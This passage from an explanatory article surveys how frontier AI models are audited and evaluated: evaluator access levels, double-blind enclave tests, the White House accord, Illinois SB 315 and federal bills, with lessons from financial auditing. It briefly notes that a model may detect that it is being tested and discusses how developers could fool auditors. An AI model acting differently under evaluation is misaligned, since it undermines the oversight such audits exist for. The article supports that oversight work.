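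If the company had deleted the records and told its staff to keep quiet, the AAL-2 auditor would probably miss the problem too. AAL-4 is supposed to rule out such deception through continuous checking, but Brundage and colleagues say it needs more research first. METR had something like AAL-2 access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but on only one question.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the conditions behind them change, such as when the company updates the model. The auditor would give its full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. They call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Their scheme has no penalty of its own for a false claim, and they acknowledge that it needs real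 standards and strong incentives to meet them.

### What evaluators would be allowed to see

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators as well as their own. They don't have to use independent evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

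Signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time. The Code says this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't define any of them in practical terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests what each might mean:

| Access level | What the evaluator can do | Information about the model | Matching term in the Code |
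|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal numbers | Substantial | State of the art |
| AL3 | See all of them, and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The Commission has not adopted these levels, so a company could argue that AL1 is always enough.

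AL2 helps a lot with rare behaviour. Suppose that a model gives a certain dangerous four-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. An AL1 evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. An AL2 evaluator can look up the probability that the model gives to each word. If each one is 10%, the whole answer has a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000.

The evaluator gets this from a single calculation if it already knows which answer to look for. A popular product could give that answer many times a day. At AL3, the evaluator can also retrain the model to stop refusing, then find out what the model can do.

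Time matters as much as access. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days to test a model before its release, and some get none. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Companies' worries about leaks have some basis, because outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities. *Expanding External Access* recommends precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and tools that let evaluators analyse a model without copying it. These take staff time to run, but they are a good answer to companies that say they can't show outsiders anything.

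Readers also need to know how much access an evaluator had. Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards, on which the evaluator reports who it is, what it tested and how, what access and resources it had, how it protected the test from interference, who reviewed the work, and what interests it has, such as payments from the developer. A card published with o3's first FrontierMath score would have disclosed OpenAI's stake in the benchmark. Cards take little work to prepare, and evaluators could start using them immediately. They would help readers take conflicts of interest into account, though they would not remove them.

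### A test the developer cannot read

When an evaluator sends secret test questions to a closed model through the company's normal service, the company receives a copy. The company may promise to delete the questions, but they could still end up in the training data for its next model, perhaps by accident. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own computers, but the company would have to hand over the weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

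Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a pilot in August in which neither side had to give up its secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the method:

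1. One party starts up an enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running inside. Each party compares this with the fingerprint it expects, and sends nothing unless they match.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
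4. Each party reads the other's code with the secret parts blacked out. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. When both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

AVERI's staff then graded the answers. Google could see neither the questions nor the model's responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. OpenMined had tried an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024, but that test used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of data, all of it public.

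The pilot did not fully carry out step 4. Google used some of its own secret code to run Gemini, and rewriting that code would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this meant it could not inspect all the code or limit it to approved functions, and it accepted the arrangement.

A bigger weakness was that Google both owned the model and provided the cloud. An enclave protects the evaluator as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not work together to break it, and Google had the most to gain from seeing the questions. Google's own service also verified the signed fingerprint, which Trask and colleagues admit required more trust in the company. Nobody has suggested that Google cheated, but a later test could use another company's cloud and an independent verification service.

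The method prevents a test from leaking to the developer, but it doesn't help with questions the model was already trained on. It also doesn't prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers get, since the evaluator never sees the weights. The evaluator could roughly check this by giving both models some ordinary questions and comparing the answers. The model also still processes the test questions, so it may detect that it is being tested.

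A double-blind test would have removed much of the suspicion about o3 and FrontierMath, if Epoch had kept the problems to itself. It would not have eliminated the difference between OpenAI's score and Epoch's, or stopped Meta from entering private variants in Chatbot Arena.

Google's pilot ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. The encryption slows the computer by less than 5%, and most of the work went into legal agreements and reviewing code. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the public learned that the method can work but nothing about how safe Gemini is.

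### Promises without penalties

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published its approach to third-party assessment in August 2025. It prefers a flexible system in which each company decides when outside assessment would be useful and fits it to the risk. It argues that testing methods are still changing, that companies face different risks, and that few outsiders have both the expertise and the security to do the work.

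These are decent reasons not to write one fixed test into law, but they do not explain why the company should choose the assessor or control what the public learns. Under this system, a company pays for the review and decides what to do if its claim fails.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls on their models. Each company also promised to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether the controls work. A board committee at each company would read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any way to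 enforce it.

On 3 December the White House added deadlines: the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will also "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by the January date. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month before that meeting, less than half the time METR spent on one question. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

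The accord's published terms give little detail about what the auditors may see, and they don't require the companies to publish the findings. The companies will choose the auditors and presumably pay them.

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored how well the companies' public behaviour matched these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about half. The researchers counted only what was public, so some companies may have kept promises without saying so, but this does little to help outsiders trust their reports.

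### Laws and bills

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires an audit.

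The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement follows a year later. It will apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Each must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and that neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

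The ban on financial interests presumably does not cover the audit fee, since that would rule out every paid auditor. The ban would clearly exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it would exclude one that sells consulting on the developer's products.

Under the law, auditors mainly check whether a company does what it promised. Developers covered by the state laws must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). If a company promises in its framework to run a biological test before each release, an auditor can check that it ran one. That is useful, but the auditor could find full compliance even if the test was too easy to show anything. The public would also read only a summary, which can leave out a lot, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" did.

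Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the duties in the Act apply to every provider.

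*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks | What happens if the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | In force | The company, and outside evaluators it appoints | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
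| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | An auditor the company hires | Penalties of up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Signed; auditors due by 31 December | An auditor the company hires | Nothing specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | The company could not release the model |
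| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government staff inside the company | The government could block the model |

The SAFE AI Act most directly addresses the concern about who pays evaluators, because government evaluators would not depend on the company for their wages. They would test models both before the company used them internally and before it released them. Developers would also be liable for harm that their models' unintended actions caused to other people. But most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, and developers could produce several generations of models in that time.

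The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the original July version had backers from both parties and proposed audits and transparency reports. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led that version, has not formally joined the new one. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an OpenAI executive supports the measure. A large company may sincerely want audits, and may also know that it can afford them more easily than a small rival can.

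None of the bills is likely to become law this year. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The government already vets some models before release, but it refuses to publish the framework it uses (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A model could therefore pass without the public knowing what the review required.

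### The comparison with accountants

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like accounting firms. The comparison is good as long as it also takes into account the scandals in financial auditing.

In a financial audit, a company prepares its accounts under rules that an independent board has written. An outside firm then tests the accounts. It traces a sample of transactions to invoices, counts some of the stock in the warehouse, and asks the company's banks to confirm its balances. It then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. A company listed on an American stock exchange has to file audited accounts every year, so it cannot simply ignore an auditor who refuses to approve them.

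The company pays its auditor, and this arrangement failed badly at the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so an honest report could have lost Andersen about $52 million a year. Andersen approved accounts that left out large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

Enron is also an example of box-ticking. It moved debt into separate partnerships, and the accounting rules of the time let it leave a partnership out of its accounts if outsiders had put up at least 3% of the money. Enron designed partnerships to meet that requirement, though some failed to, and investors could not see the danger. An AI developer could similarly run every test its safety framework lists but avoid an unlisted test whose results would worry people.

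Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which added several protections. AI has few of them so far:

| Protection in US financial auditing | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| An independent board writes the accounting rules | Companies mostly write their own safety frameworks |
| Directors independent of management hire the auditor | The accord's board committee, which only reviews compliance |
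| Auditors may not sell most consulting services to a client | The Illinois ban on financial interests |
| A public body inspects the auditors' work | None |
| A listed company must file audited accounts | The EU Code's outside evaluations, with exceptions |

Even the full set of protections doesn't always work. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved those accounts for years, and for part of that time it relied on documents from a trustee instead of confirming the balances with the bank that supposedly held the money. An auditor of an AI company who reads its test records without repeating any of the tests takes the same risk.

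In the United States, the public body that inspects auditors found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors mostly pick risky ones, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right answer. The figure is still worrying because the profession has a century of practice and agreed units of measurement.

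AI auditors lack such units, as Cotra warned. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An Illinois auditor will have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for assessing how dangerous a model is.

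Businesses record each payment when it happens so that an auditor can follow the trail later, and AI companies could adopt the same habit now. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A company could log every test it runs, with the model version, harness and score, in a file that nobody can edit afterwards. An auditor could then see how many variants the company had tried before it published the best one.

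### Who would do the auditing, and what would follow

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose each qualified auditor has a 30% chance of approving a doubtful safety report. A company that quietly consults five of them has an 83% chance of finding at least one that would approve it, if their judgements are independent. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. A public body could go further by assigning the auditors and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. None of the schemes already signed or in force does this.

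A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of experts could be overcome. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 27.5 weeks of one person's work. If a full audit covered ten questions of that size, it would take 275 weeks, or six people working for a year. The six companies in the White House accord would together need 36 auditors, about as many people as METR employs. That would be a large increase for a tiny field, though any big accounting firm has a far larger staff. The harder part will be hiring people who could earn far more at the companies they audit.

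Annual audits may also be too infrequent. A developer that releases a new model every two months will release about six between audits. Test results may be out of date within a year, though an auditor's findings about how the company makes decisions should still be useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, which would require even more auditors.

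The hardest choice is what should happen after an unfavourable finding. METR judged in May that Anthropic's evidence did not support one of its conclusions, and the model stayed on sale. Under the MONITOR Act, a model without approval could not go on sale. An auditor's doubts would then have real consequences, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would try much harder to get a friendly auditor, and a mistaken objection could keep a useful product off the market.

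Regulators could start with a smaller penalty that applies to the claim instead of the model. If an auditor found that the evidence did not support a sentence in a system card, the company would have to remove the sentence or print the auditor's objection beside it. This would give the auditor some of the power that a journal editor has over a paper, but no control of the product, so it would not stop a dangerous release.
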